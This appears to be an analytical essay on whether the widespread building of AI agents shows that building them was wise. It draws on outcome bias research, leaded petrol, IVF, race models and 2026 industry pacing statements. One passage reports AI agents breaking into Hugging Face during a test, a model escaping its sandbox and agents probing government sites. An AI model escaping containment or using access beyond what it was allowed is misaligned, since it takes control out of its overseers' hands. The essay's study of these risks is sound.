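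Flew (1964), in *On Not Deriving "Ought" from "Is"*, replies that Searle conflates two uses of the word "promise". A detached observer can report that Jones did what a community calls promising without accepting any of the community's rules. The "ought" follows only when a speaker uses the word without reservation and so endorses the institution of promising. Flew compares "promise" with words such as "infidel". A historian can report that a man met the believers' conditions for being an infidel without thinking anything was wrong with him.

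Philosophers still disagree about who won that exchange, but even if Searle did, his argument would not show that building agents was wise. His derivation relies on an institution with a rule that saying certain words creates a duty. No comparable rule makes building a product wise because a company has released it. The closest thing is the business habit of calling any product that sells a "success", but someone can call agents a success in that sense and still think they should not exist.

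The numbered argument does not depend on Hume. "She took the motorway" does not entail "the motorway was quicker", even though both are factual statements. Someone who rejects Hume's rule still needs a reason, beyond the fact that developers built agents, to think agents were better than the alternatives.

### Trusting the people who chose

One might infer that building agents was wise from the premise that builders know best. Developers have seen test results that outsiders have not, so their decision to go ahead could be evidence of what they saw. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, the psychologists Baron and Hershey (1988) call this kind of private knowledge "actor information" and accept that it can be reasonable to infer it from what happened. If a surgeon who has studied the scans recommends an operation, the family can reasonably conclude that the scans favored it.

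But the family's inference works only if the surgeon wants what the family wants. A developer keeps much of the profit from an agent but bears only part of the harm, and competition may push it to build something it would rather nobody built. Test results are also mainly evidence of how a system behaves, and developers have no special knowledge of what millions of people will do with it. People at AI companies also disagree with one another, and Karnofsky is among those who are worried.

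Another possible argument that building agents was wise is that users chose them. This is decent evidence that agents benefit the people who use them, since most people can tell whether a product saves them time. It is weaker evidence about people who did not choose an agent but are affected by one, such as someone whose files a colleague's agent deletes from a shared folder. Users can also choose only among the products on sale, so their choice does not show whether developers could have built better tools instead. Some users hardly chose at all, because an employer bought the agent for them.

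### "Nothing terrible has happened"

The third premise is that the critics warned of disaster and none came. Even if this is true, it is often only weak evidence that the risk was low. If the chance of a disaster over some period was 1%, the chance of a quiet period was 99%. If the chance of a disaster was 10%, which would be alarming, the chance of a quiet period was still 90%. We therefore learn very little from a quiet period about whether the risk was 1% or 10%.

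People tend to give good results more credit than they deserve. Baron and Hershey ran five experiments in which they told participants everything the decision-maker knew, including the odds, so the outcome added no relevant information. In the first, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania rated fifteen medical decisions. One concerned a 55-year-old man whose chest pain had forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decided to go ahead. Each student rated this decision twice, well apart in the sequence, once after reading that the operation succeeded and once after reading that the patient died.

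*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the bypass case online with 692 people. Each participant saw only one version, so nobody could repeat an earlier answer from memory.

| Decision | Study | Average rating after a good outcome | Average rating after a bad outcome | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician chooses the bypass | Baron and Hershey | 0.85 | −0.05 | −3 to 3 |
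| Physician chooses the bypass | Aiyer and colleagues | 1.81 | 0.45 | −3 to 3 |
| Patient chooses the bypass | Aiyer and colleagues | 1.76 | 0.90 | −3 to 3 |
| Man takes an 80% chance of $300 over a certain $200 | Baron and Hershey | 7.5 | −6.5 | −30 to 30 |

The last row comes from the third of the original experiments, in which 40 people judged bets settled by a fair roulette wheel, so nobody could suspect the gambler of having inside information. Their ratings also depended on the result of the option he turned down. When he took the certain $200, they rated him 15.1 if the bet would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

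The other three experiments examined possible explanations. In the second, Baron and Hershey asked 41 people how much weight they gave to each argument for and against the decisions. A bad result seemed to draw attention to the arguments against, but only in some cases, so this could not explain the whole effect. In the fourth, 29 people learned that the physician neither performed the operation nor had any further information. The analysis included only ratings from people who said the outcome should not affect their ratings, but these people still expected physicians with good outcomes to be more competent in future, by about 3 points on a 100-point scale.

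In the fifth and most telling experiment, Baron and Hershey asked 111 students to imagine another student choosing decks of cards for both of them. Each would win $20 for a red card. In one version, the other student drew first from a "mystery deck" of unknown composition, then switched to an ordinary deck. After two wins, 13 of 29 participants became more willing to let this person choose for them again, and one became less willing. After two losses, 3 of 29 became more willing and 12 became less willing. Yet the student who lost had made the better decision, because drawing a black card from the mystery deck is a reason to switch, while drawing a red one is a reason to stay.

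Aiyer and colleagues found larger effects than those in the original bypass case, at 1.10 standard deviations when the physician decided and 0.77 when the patient did. They note that neither their study nor the original first experiment included people who never learned the outcome. The bypass ratings therefore cannot show whether success raises people's opinion of a decision or failure lowers it, and only the first would make the developers of agents look wiser than they were. The card experiment partly answers this question, because participants stated their willingness before they knew anything about the other student's choices, and wins raised that willingness.

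It is less clear that everyone who lets outcomes count when judging a decision is making a mistake by their own standards. Nearly all the Pennsylvania students the experimenters asked said that outcomes should not matter. In the replication, only 44 people said so, although they showed the bias too.

Outcomes can be legitimate evidence when nobody knows the odds, as with AI. Baron and Hershey note that someone who draws cards from an unknown deck learns about the deck. People likewise learn about the odds from each month of using agents, and what they learn should influence whether they continue. It has less bearing on whether starting was wise, since nobody had this evidence then. The odds may also be different for a much more capable agent.

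### Leaded petrol and IVF

In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, discovered that a small amount of tetraethyl lead stopped car engines knocking. Leaded petrol went on sale in 1923. The following year, five workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died after exposure to the additive, and in May 1925 the US Surgeon General held a conference on whether it was safe. An industry representative there called the additive a gift of God. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, had warned that the harm would develop so slowly that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public noticed.

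A government committee then examined 252 drivers and garage workers over several months. It found no good grounds for a ban, but wanted the research to continue in case slower effects appeared. Sales resumed, and by the mid-1930s about 90% of the petrol sold in the United States contained lead. For decades the industry paid for most of the research on whether the lead was harmful.

A defender of leaded petrol could have used all three premises in 1950. General Motors and its partners knew more about the additive than anyone, motorists were happily buying the petrol, and nothing terrible seemed to have happened. But lead was building up in people's bodies, and views changed when researchers started measuring it. In the 1960s the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that people carried far more lead than was natural. In the late 1970s, average lead levels in Americans' blood fell by more than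 a third as refiners used less lead, and other studies linked even modest exposure to lower intelligence in children. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

Later evidence therefore overturned an impression that widespread use had helped to create. But that evidence shows only that leaded petrol turned out badly, and calling the 1925 decision unwise on that ground alone would be outcome bias in the other direction. The strong case against the decision rests on what people knew in 1925: lead was a familiar poison that accumulates slowly, Henderson had described how the harm could escape notice, and Midgley's own group had found that alcohol also prevented knocking. That case would have been just as strong if leaded petrol had proved harmless.

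In 1971 Britain's Medical Research Council refused to fund the work of Robert Edwards and Patrick Steptoe, the pioneers of in vitro fertilization (IVF), in which doctors fertilize an egg outside the body and place the embryo in the womb. The council refused partly because its advisers wanted studies in other primates first. That year the American bioethicist Leon Kass argued that nobody could find out whether IVF harmed children without creating some children that way, and that those children could not consent to the risk. Edwards and Steptoe continued with private money, and the first IVF baby, Louise Brown, was born in July 1978.

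The first IVF baby was healthy, which proved that IVF could work. Her health was almost no evidence that it was safe, since a procedure that harmed one child in twenty would produce a healthy first baby 95% of the time. Researchers addressed the worry about safety through decades of follow-up, comparing large numbers of IVF children with others. Most IVF children were healthy, but premature birth and some birth defects were somewhat more common among them, partly because clinics often transferred several embryos at once and so produced twins and triplets. Many clinics responded by transferring one at a time.

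Use of IVF contributed more to the evidence about its safety than use of leaded petrol did to the evidence about lead, because without IVF births there would have been no children to follow up. Researchers still had to study those children. The good results also don't refute Kass's point about consent. If it was wrong in 1978 to impose an unknown risk on a child, the child's good health doesn't make it right, though one might reply that this particular child could not have existed otherwise.

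Other objections to IVF never depended on whether it was safe. The Catholic Church teaches that IVF is wrong even when it goes perfectly, because it separates conception from sex and usually involves discarding embryos, so showing that the children are healthy does not refute this objection. Most people have come to accept IVF anyway, some because they disagree with the Church's reasons and some, probably, because they know a family that used it.

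### How people come to approve of what exists

Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002) studied something close to this in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*. They surveyed 288 people in California in the week before the 2000 US presidential election. Each person read one of five forecasts, attributed to experts, that ranged from a clear win for Al Gore to a clear win for George W. Bush, and then rated how desirable each presidency would be from 1 to 9. Republicans rated each candidate higher when the forecast favored him. Democrats did the same for Gore, but their weaker tendency to do so for Bush fell just short of statistical significance. People without a party showed no reliable shift.

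A forecast that a candidate will win might be a reason to think better of him, if it means that many other voters have seen something in him. Kay and colleagues designed a second study to avoid this problem. They told 203 Stanford students that, according to the university's trustees, there was a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of a change in tuition fees. The change was either a rise or a cut, and either very large or small. Students rated a large change more favorably the more likely it seemed, even when it was a rise. Likelihood made no difference to their ratings of small changes. Kay and colleagues concluded that people rationalize outcomes they care about, whether or not they want them.

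*Inaugurating Rationalization* (Laurin, 2018) looked at what happens when an expected change becomes real. In the first of its three field studies, according to *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable* in the magazine Pacific Standard, 29 San Franciscans gave their opinion of a ban on selling plastic water bottles the day before it took effect, and 50 gave theirs the following week. The second group was more favorable.

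The second study looked at an Ontario law that banned smoking in parks and on restaurant patios. Smokers first reported how much of their smoking they did in such places. Later, 127 of them answered again just before the law took effect and 121 just after. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* reports that the second group remembered less smoking in those places than they had originally reported, while the first group did not change their account.

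For the third study, Laurin surveyed 621 Americans about Donald Trump in December 2016, in the week before his January 2017 inauguration, and in the three days after it. After the inauguration, nearly twice as many participants had become more positive about him as had become more negative. The shift appeared even among people who had wanted somebody else to win.

None of these studies was about AI, and Laurin measured changes over days or weeks. Related research has a mixed record. FORRT's *Victim Derogation and Victim Enhancement as Alternate Routes to System Justification*, an entry in a catalog of replications, lists a failed 2026 attempt in Japan to replicate a later study by Kay and others on how people defend their social system. Still, the experiments give some reason to discount a rise in approval soon after a technology becomes part of everyday life.

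The size of the discount should depend on how much people have learned in the meantime. A smoker may discover that stepping off the patio is only a small nuisance, and an office worker who dreaded agents may find that they handle expense claims well. In such cases, the change of attitude would be a response to evidence. Kay and colleagues made a similar criticism of earlier election studies, which compared attitudes before and after a vote without controlling for what happened in between.

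Laurin tried to rule this out. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?*, attitudes to Trump improved whether or not participants said they had recently learned something that changed their opinion of him. This result and the short gap between surveys both help, although people are not always aware of what has influenced them.

A more ambitious reply is that rationalization can be a way of learning. In *Rationalization is rational*, Cushman (2019) says that people rationalize when they act first and then invent the beliefs and desires that would have made the action rational. They often go on to adopt these beliefs and desires. He argues that this can be useful because people act partly from habit, instinct and social custom, which may contain good sense that nobody has put into words. Inventing reasons afterward can make some of it explicit.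 Perhaps some engineers built agents because everyone around them was doing so, and only later worked out what agents were good for.

Cushman's argument is about people explaining their own actions, so it fits those engineers better than it fits the public. The students at Stanford, for example, did not set their own fees. Even a good reason discovered afterward counts toward wisdom ex ante only if it is true and the information behind it was available when the engineers made their decision.

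## How competition weakens developers' choices as evidence

An AI company's decision to build an agent is evidence that building was wise only to the extent that the company would have held back if building had been unwise. Similarly, a family can learn something from a surgeon's decision to operate because the surgeon would probably have decided differently after seeing bad scans. Competition makes it harder for AI companies to hold back, so outsiders learn less from their decisions to build.

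### What a decision to build is worth

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation supports a hypothesis. It is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Suppose a developer with no rivals builds agents with probability 0.9 if building is wise and 0.3 if it is unwise, because developers sometimes misread their test results or want the money. The likelihood ratio is then 0.9 / 0.3, or 3. If an observer starts with even odds that building is wise, seeing the developer build raises those odds to 3 to 1, which is a probability of 75%.

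If the developer has rivals, it may lose its customers and its best engineers by holding back, so in this example it builds with probability 0.99 if building is wise and 0.95 if it is not. The ratio of these probabilities falls to about 1.04, so seeing the same decision to build raises an observer's confidence that building is wise only from 50% to 51%.

| Pressure on the developer | Builds if wise | Builds if unwise | Probability that building is wise, if it builds | The same, if it holds back |
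|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.3 | 75% | 12.5% |
| Moderate | 0.95 | 0.6 | 61% | 11% |
| Strong | 0.99 | 0.95 | 51% | 17% |

Under strong pressure to build, holding back is more informative than building. It lowers an observer's confidence that building is wise from 50% to 17%, while building raises it by one point. But on these numbers only about three in a hundred developers hold back, and some do so for mundane reasons, such as running out of money, that reveal little about whether building is wise.

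The probabilities are invented, and the middle row is for someone who thinks the pressure on AI companies is moderate. Competition weakens the evidence, but in every row the decision to build still counts, slightly or strongly, in favor of building being wise.

Developers' choices can be multiplied together as evidence only if each developer judged the matter separately. Starting from even odds, if one unpressured developer's choice triples the odds, ten separate choices would raise them to 59,049 to one. But if the first developer decided freely and the other nine would have followed it whatever they thought, the odds stay at three to one. Even developers who make up their own minds read the same papers, rely on many of the same tests and hire one another's staff, so a misleading test can mislead all of them together. People who thought it foolish to build powerful AI also mostly did not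 start companies to build it, so a survey of developers is to some extent a survey of people who already favored building it.

### Two markets that look the same from outside

The tables below show two imaginary markets, each with two firms that must decide whether to build agents. The first number in each cell is Firm A's payoff and the second is Firm B's.

| Market 1 | Firm B builds | Firm B holds back |
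|---|---|---|
| **Firm A builds** | 5, 5 | 6, 1 |
| **Firm A holds back** | 1, 6 | 3, 3 |

| Market 2 | Firm B builds | Firm B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A builds** | 2, 2 | 6, 1 |
| **Firm A holds back** | 1, 6 | 3, 3 |

In both markets, Firm A does better by building, regardless of what Firm B does. If B holds back, A gets 6 by building and 3 by holding back. If B builds, A gets 5 or 2 by building, depending on the market, and 1 by holding back. B faces the same payoffs, so both firms build.

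In Market 1 this benefits the firms, which get 5 each instead of the 3 each they would have got from joint restraint. In Market 2 they get 2 each, and both would have preferred restraint. Game theorists call the second case a prisoner's dilemma, and in July 2026 the news site Axios applied the term to AI companies in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The firms act the same way in both markets, so someone who watches only their actions can't tell which market they are in.

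If someone offered the firms a binding agreement to hold back, those in Market 1 would refuse it and those in Market 2 would sign. A developer's willingness to sign such an agreement with its rivals may therefore be better evidence than its decision to build.

But these are the firms' payoffs, and everyone else's may differ. Two airlines in a price war are in Market 2. Both would welcome an agreement to stop, but it would leave their passengers worse off. Two firms in Market 1 might both profit from building something that harms the public. So an industry that asks for joint restraint might be worried about a catastrophe, or it might want to avoid competition, as a cartel does.

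### Racing on safety

Developers usually decide how careful to be as well as whether to build. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which several teams try to build the first powerful AI and each can get ahead by skimping on precautions. Every team in the model fears a disaster but cuts its precautions anyway, whereas Karnofsky had pictured such racers as people who ignored conventional wisdom about safety.

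Each of *n* teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

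In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose a team reduces its safety by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing, so it gains *εse*/*μ*. But it would have won anyway in one case out of *n*, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by *ε*, which lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*. Teams keep reducing safety until the gain equals the loss, at *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If this value is above 1, they take full precautions.

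With two bitter rivals (*e* = 1) and *μ* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half. Each wins half the time and succeeds in half of its wins, so it has a one-in-four chance of getting a working AI. If both had taken full precautions, each would have had a one-in-two chance. The same problem arises in Market 2, except that developers there have only two options, while these teams can choose any level of safety.

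The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give the following chances of disaster when *μ* = 1.

| What teams know about capability | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity between them both make disaster more likely in this model. But extra teams can help when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that took big risks. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that it is always safest for teams to know no one's capability, including their own. If teams know everyone's capability, the leader takes risks only when the runner-up is close behind. When enmity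 is lower, this is safer than each team knowing only its own capability.

In the model, every team knows exactly how likely its AI is to cause a disaster. Its precautions depend on how many rivals it has and how much it dislikes them, so an outsider who saw a team cutting corners could not conclude that the team thought the danger was small.

Real companies face less pressure than the teams in the model, where one team wins and the rest get nothing, no team can stay out, and any increase in safety reduces speed by the same amount. Several companies sell agents profitably at once, and some precautions pay for themselves because an agent that deletes customers' files is bad for business. The model's percentages are therefore not forecasts, but competition can still lead careful people to behave carelessly.

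### When one optimist is enough

A bad idea can get built even without rivalry. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, consider people who care only about the common good but disagree about whether a project serves it. If any one of them can go ahead alone, the most optimistic person's judgment determines whether the project happens.

Suppose building an agent would be a mistake, and each of ten developers has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding otherwise. The chance that all ten get it right is 0.9^10, or about 35%. The chance that at least one builds it is therefore about 65%, even though each developer is 90% reliable. In general, if each of *N* developers errs with probability *p*, the chance that at least one builds it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

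The problem arises even if nobody is greedy or biased. It resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the person who most overestimated the object's worth. It is also the reverse of Condorcet's jury theorem. As a group grows, the average of its independent judgments tends toward the truth, but the highest judgment drifts further above it, and the highest one determines whether somebody acts. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a grazier who imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859, which plenty of other people could have done but hadn't.

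Even if no developer felt any pressure, the news that *somebody* has built an agent is therefore weak evidence that building is wise. Suppose each of the ten developers approves building with probability 0.9 when it is wise and 0.1 when it isn't, and an observer starts out 50% confident that it is wise. If the observer picks one developer in advance and that one builds, the probability rises to 90%. If the observer only hears that at least one of the ten has built, the likelihood ratio is about 1 / 0.65, and the probability rises to about 61%.

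Competition can then multiply the error. One overoptimistic developer releases an agent, and the others follow to stay competitive. Ten developers could end up selling agents because of one developer's mistake, and their releases would look like a consensus in favor of building them.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position should raise their standards, each asking what the project is worth assuming everyone else is less keen on it. In their worked example, an initiative is as likely to be good as bad and people's estimates are noisy. Someone acting alone should go ahead whenever their estimate is above zero. With two people, the threshold rises to 0.54 times the typical error, and with four it equals the typical error. Another remedy is to keep one's opinion but leave the decision to the group or to existing institutions.

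*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that, by Bostrom and colleagues' own admission, history does not support their case for conformity. The objection has some force. Edwards and Steptoe developed IVF without official backing, and most people are now glad they did. If everybody had to agree before anybody could try something new, many good things would never have happened. How much the curse matters depends on how often contested projects turn out badly and how much harm they do when that happens. Experience with ordinary inventions may be a poor guide to inventions that could do far more damage.

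The 65% figure also assumes that the developers err independently. If they all rely on the same flawed test, either all of them make the mistake or none does, and the chance that somebody wrongly builds falls back to 10%. This weakens the curse, but it also means that ten approvals are no stronger evidence than one.

### Getting stuck with an early choice

Once enough firms have built the same thing, its popularity can become a reason to keep choosing it. The economist W. Brian Arthur gave the standard account of this effect in a 1989 article on competing technologies and "lock-in by historical events". In his model, customers with different preferences arrive in random order and choose between two technologies. Each technology becomes more attractive as more people adopt it, because its makers gain experience and others build products around it.

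Suppose tool-lovers rate a tool at 10 and an agent at 7, agent-lovers do the reverse, and each sale of a product raises its rating by a point for all later customers. At first everyone buys the product they prefer. But if several agent-lovers happen to arrive in a row and put agents four sales ahead, the next tool-lover will rate the agent higher too. From then on everyone buys agents, which widens the lead. If the same customers had arrived in a different order, tools could have won instead. The winner's market share therefore shows which product got ahead early, but it may not show which technology was better.

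Robin Cowan's 1990 study of nuclear reactors is a well-known application. Most of the world's nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as a coolant. The US Navy had chosen the design for submarines, where compactness mattered. This gave American manufacturers a head start when governments wanted civilian power stations quickly, and they extended it with subsidies and by selling plants below cost. Some engineers believed that gas-cooled or heavy-water reactors would have been better for generating electricity. By the time those designs had matured, they could not match light-water reactors' years of operating experience.

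Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis have long doubted claims that markets get locked in to inferior technologies. In 1990 they reexamined the most famous example, in which the QWERTY keyboard keeps out a faster rival, and found that the evidence for the rival's superiority was poor and came partly from its inventor. In a 1995 article they separated three situations that people lump together as lock-in. In the first, history affected the outcome without making it worse. In the second, people chose sensibly on the information they had and regretted it later. In the third, people ended up with something worse when a better option was known and achievable at the time. Liebowitz and Margolis regard only the third as a real failure, and think that convincing examples are scarce. They argue that the owner of a better technology can profit by subsidizing early customers until it catches up.

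Their reply applies fairly closely to the question about agents. A decision that people regret only because of what they learned later can still have been wise when it was made. Anyone who says that the world is locked into agents by mistake has to show that a better alternative was available and that somebody could have known this at the time. Karnofsky's 2012 advice shows that people knew of an alternative, but not that it would have been as useful.

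But the reply works only if someone can collect the gains. The owner of a better keyboard can charge for it. If the main advantage of tools is a lower risk of global catastrophe, no company can charge everyone who benefits, so there is little profit from which to subsidize early customers.

Lock-in may also be weaker for agents than for reactors. A developer can largely turn an agent back into a tool by withdrawing its permissions, but no change of settings can turn a light-water reactor into a gas-cooled one. The habits and business processes that people have built around agents are probably harder to reverse.

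### What developers say they would do without rivals

Developers' behavior can't show which of the two markets they are in, but in 2026 several of them roughly indicated which one they think it is. In June, Anthropic floated a global mechanism for slowing or even pausing AI development, provided that the leading labs took part and could prove it, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reports that in July more than 1,100 employees of leading labs, including Amodei, signed a petition asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Axios reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development"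 so that society could prepare.

Amodei gave the fullest answer in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), where he wrote that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom and proposed three steps. The first was to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and Anthropic committed to it without waiting for anyone else. The second and third, limits on the rate of progress among democratic countries and then globally, required others to join. He argued, as a firm in Market 2 would, that a coordinated slowdown would buy time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage" or the American lead.

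However, he does not say that he would stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not get there first, the benefits are great, and he thinks developers can make AI safe. (He adds that Anthropic would stop if it lost that belief.) Only the first reason is about rivals, so without them he would apparently build the same sort of thing more slowly. Neither he nor Altman suggests that their company would have built tools instead. Even taken at face value, their statements are evidence about the pace of development, but not much evidence about the old choice between tools and agents.

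Amodei also gives a reason for having built agents that is unrelated to competition. He writes that when people first called for a pause in 2023, models could not act coherently as agents, so there was little to study. He compares studying them to researching human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, and he calls today's models a "gold mine" of insight into what can go wrong. This is a serious argument, since some failures probably appear only in systems that act. But it supports building enough agents to study, which is much less than selling them to millions of people. Developers could also repeat the argument at every later stage, when today's agents seem as uninformative as the 2023 models do now.

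### Pauses, and the charge that pressure is an excuse

Some developers also slowed down, which counts for more than statements alone. Altman said that OpenAI had to pause training in July, after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed-off environment meant to contain it. In late September, OpenAI stopped training its latest models again, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on government websites. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to have to pause again (quoted in Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government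 sites*). It restarted training on October 1.

By the arithmetic above, holding back under pressure is informative, and these pauses suggest that OpenAI thought it unwise to carry on as it was. They are weaker evidence about agents in general, because OpenAI paused the training of new models but kept selling the agents it already had. The pauses were also brief, and each followed an embarrassing incident. In September, OpenAI was short of computing power too and had closed its $200-a-month plan to new customers, as Siddiqui (2026) noted in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Pausing training may therefore have been less of a sacrifice than usual.

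Without an incident to prompt it, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei calls the six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and Chinese ones rarely more than six to twelve months behind. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) is less impressed. In his group's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, because other research continues in the meantime, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic could therefore be sincere in giving up six weeks of commercial lead and still do little to postpone the danger. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asks whether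 anyone could tell the delay from a natural gap between training runs, which is hard to answer from outside the company.

David Sacks, who was the White House's AI czar until March 2026, thinks talk of pressure is an excuse. He told Anthropic and OpenAI that they *are* the frontier, so if they didn't want superintelligence, they could simply "agree not to build it." Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks also accused them of wanting to suspend antitrust law so they could form a cartel. Critics with quite different politics are suspicious too. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei about the race to the bottom but points out that Anthropic was winning the race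 and preparing to sell shares to the public. Elsewhere he says Amodei was not concerned enough to delay the sale, which went ahead in November.

The pauses support Sacks's case by showing that a company can stop for a while without a law or a treaty, but not that it could stop for years. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who spoke to Fortune (2026), called the temporary slowdowns a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". An agreement between two companies would not bind the others, some of which are only months behind.

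A better version of the charge is that developers create the pressure they complain about. Amodei accepts that a leading company speeds up the whole field, but he thinks this is worth it because a leader can also pull others toward better safety practices, which he calls a "race to the top". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic induces its rivals to race on both capabilities and safety, and that this is a bad trade-off if even the best safety practices are inadequate. Each company can truthfully say that the others leave it little choice, even though it adds to the pressure on them.

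Whichever side is right about the excuse, its position limits how it can use the company's decision to build as evidence. A company that pleads competitive pressure can't also offer its decision as a sign that building was wise, because the pressure explains the decision whether or not building was wise. A critic who insists that the company was free to refuse has to use a higher row of the table, where the decision counts for more. The critic can still say that the company wanted the profits and left the risks to others. But then self-interest replaces pressure as the explanation, and the critic needs evidence that the company would have built regardless of the danger.

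### What competition does reveal

Although competition weakens developers' choices as evidence on one question, it strengthens them as evidence about whether people want agents. If a single company sold AI and offered only agents, its sales would reveal little about whether people wanted them. With many sellers, a company that thinks customers would prefer a well-made tool can offer one and win those customers. Friedrich Hayek called competition a "discovery procedure" because it reveals facts about what people want that nobody could have worked out beforehand. Agents have held up under this competition, and so has Gwern's prediction that people would choose them unless they were considerably worse than tools. Critics of agents should accept this as evidence of their value.

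An agent's success in the market is evidence of its value to buyers, but its price leaves out any risk to other people, so competition can't reveal that risk. Suppose an agent is worth 10 points to its user and does 15 points of expected harm spread across everyone else. It will outsell a harmless tool worth 8 points to the user, and the more competitive the market, the more reliably it will do so.

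Market evidence is also better when buyers can choose freely. A company that buys an agent because its competitors have one may itself be in Market 2, spending money only to keep up. People who use a chat window that offers both plain answers and actions on websites can pick either without changing products or falling behind anyone. How they divide their time between the two would be better evidence of what users value than the number of agents on sale.

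## Whether inevitability makes the advice against agents pointless

If competition pushes every developer toward agents, and one optimist is enough to release them, then perhaps somebody was always going to build them, and advice against building them can look pointless. This argument relies on the principle that "ought implies can", which means that nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do.

1. Somebody was bound to build agents.
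2. If somebody was bound to build agents, people could not have refrained from building them.
3. If people could not have refrained, it is not true that they ought to have refrained.
4. So it was never true that people ought to have refrained from building agents.

The conclusion follows from the premises. But if nobody could have refrained from building agents, the developers who did no wrong by building them also didn't choose wisely, because a wise choice requires an alternative.

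### Will not and cannot

"Somebody was bound to build agents" can be a confident forecast, like "somebody is bound to speed on this motorway tonight", which we can predict even though every driver could slow down. It can also mean that nothing anyone did could have prevented it, which is the stronger claim the second premise needs. Gwern made only the forecast, since he allowed that something might stop agents. Their spread supports his forecast but is much weaker evidence of what would have happened if people had tried harder to hold back.

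Political philosophers have argued over the same step from "will not" to "cannot". *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy* (Estlund, 2011) considers the complaint that socialist theories of justice must be false because people are too selfish to live by them. Estlund grants, for the sake of argument, that people are that selfish and that ought implies can, but still denies that the theories are false. On his definition, a person can do something if, "were she to try and not give up, she would tend to succeed". Someone might draw the jack of hearts from a shuffled deck, but nobody has the ability to do it, because trying doesn't help. A chief executive who tries not to release an agent, and doesn't give up, will nearly always succeed unless the board replaces them first.

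An executive might answer that they could not *bring themselves* to hold back while rivals raced ahead. Estlund's example is Bill, who leaves his household garbage by the road. Bill has no phobia or illness, and he wishes he had more willpower, but he is too selfish to bring himself to take the garbage to the dump. It would be silly to conclude that he may therefore keep leaving it by the road. Estlund then imagines Nina, Kim and eventually the whole human race making the same excuse. If it fails for Bill, it fails for each of them, however many there are. It also fails for the leaders of an industry, even if none of them can bring themselves to hold back.

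Estlund allows that some demands are too much to ask of people. Giving up a company is a lot to ask, though perhaps not when the alternative is a serious risk to strangers' lives. He also distinguishes excuses from justifications. A person too frightened to cross a high glass bridge to save someone may escape blame, but they still ought to cross. Developers under heavy pressure might deserve some sympathy for the same reason, but that wouldn't make what they did right.

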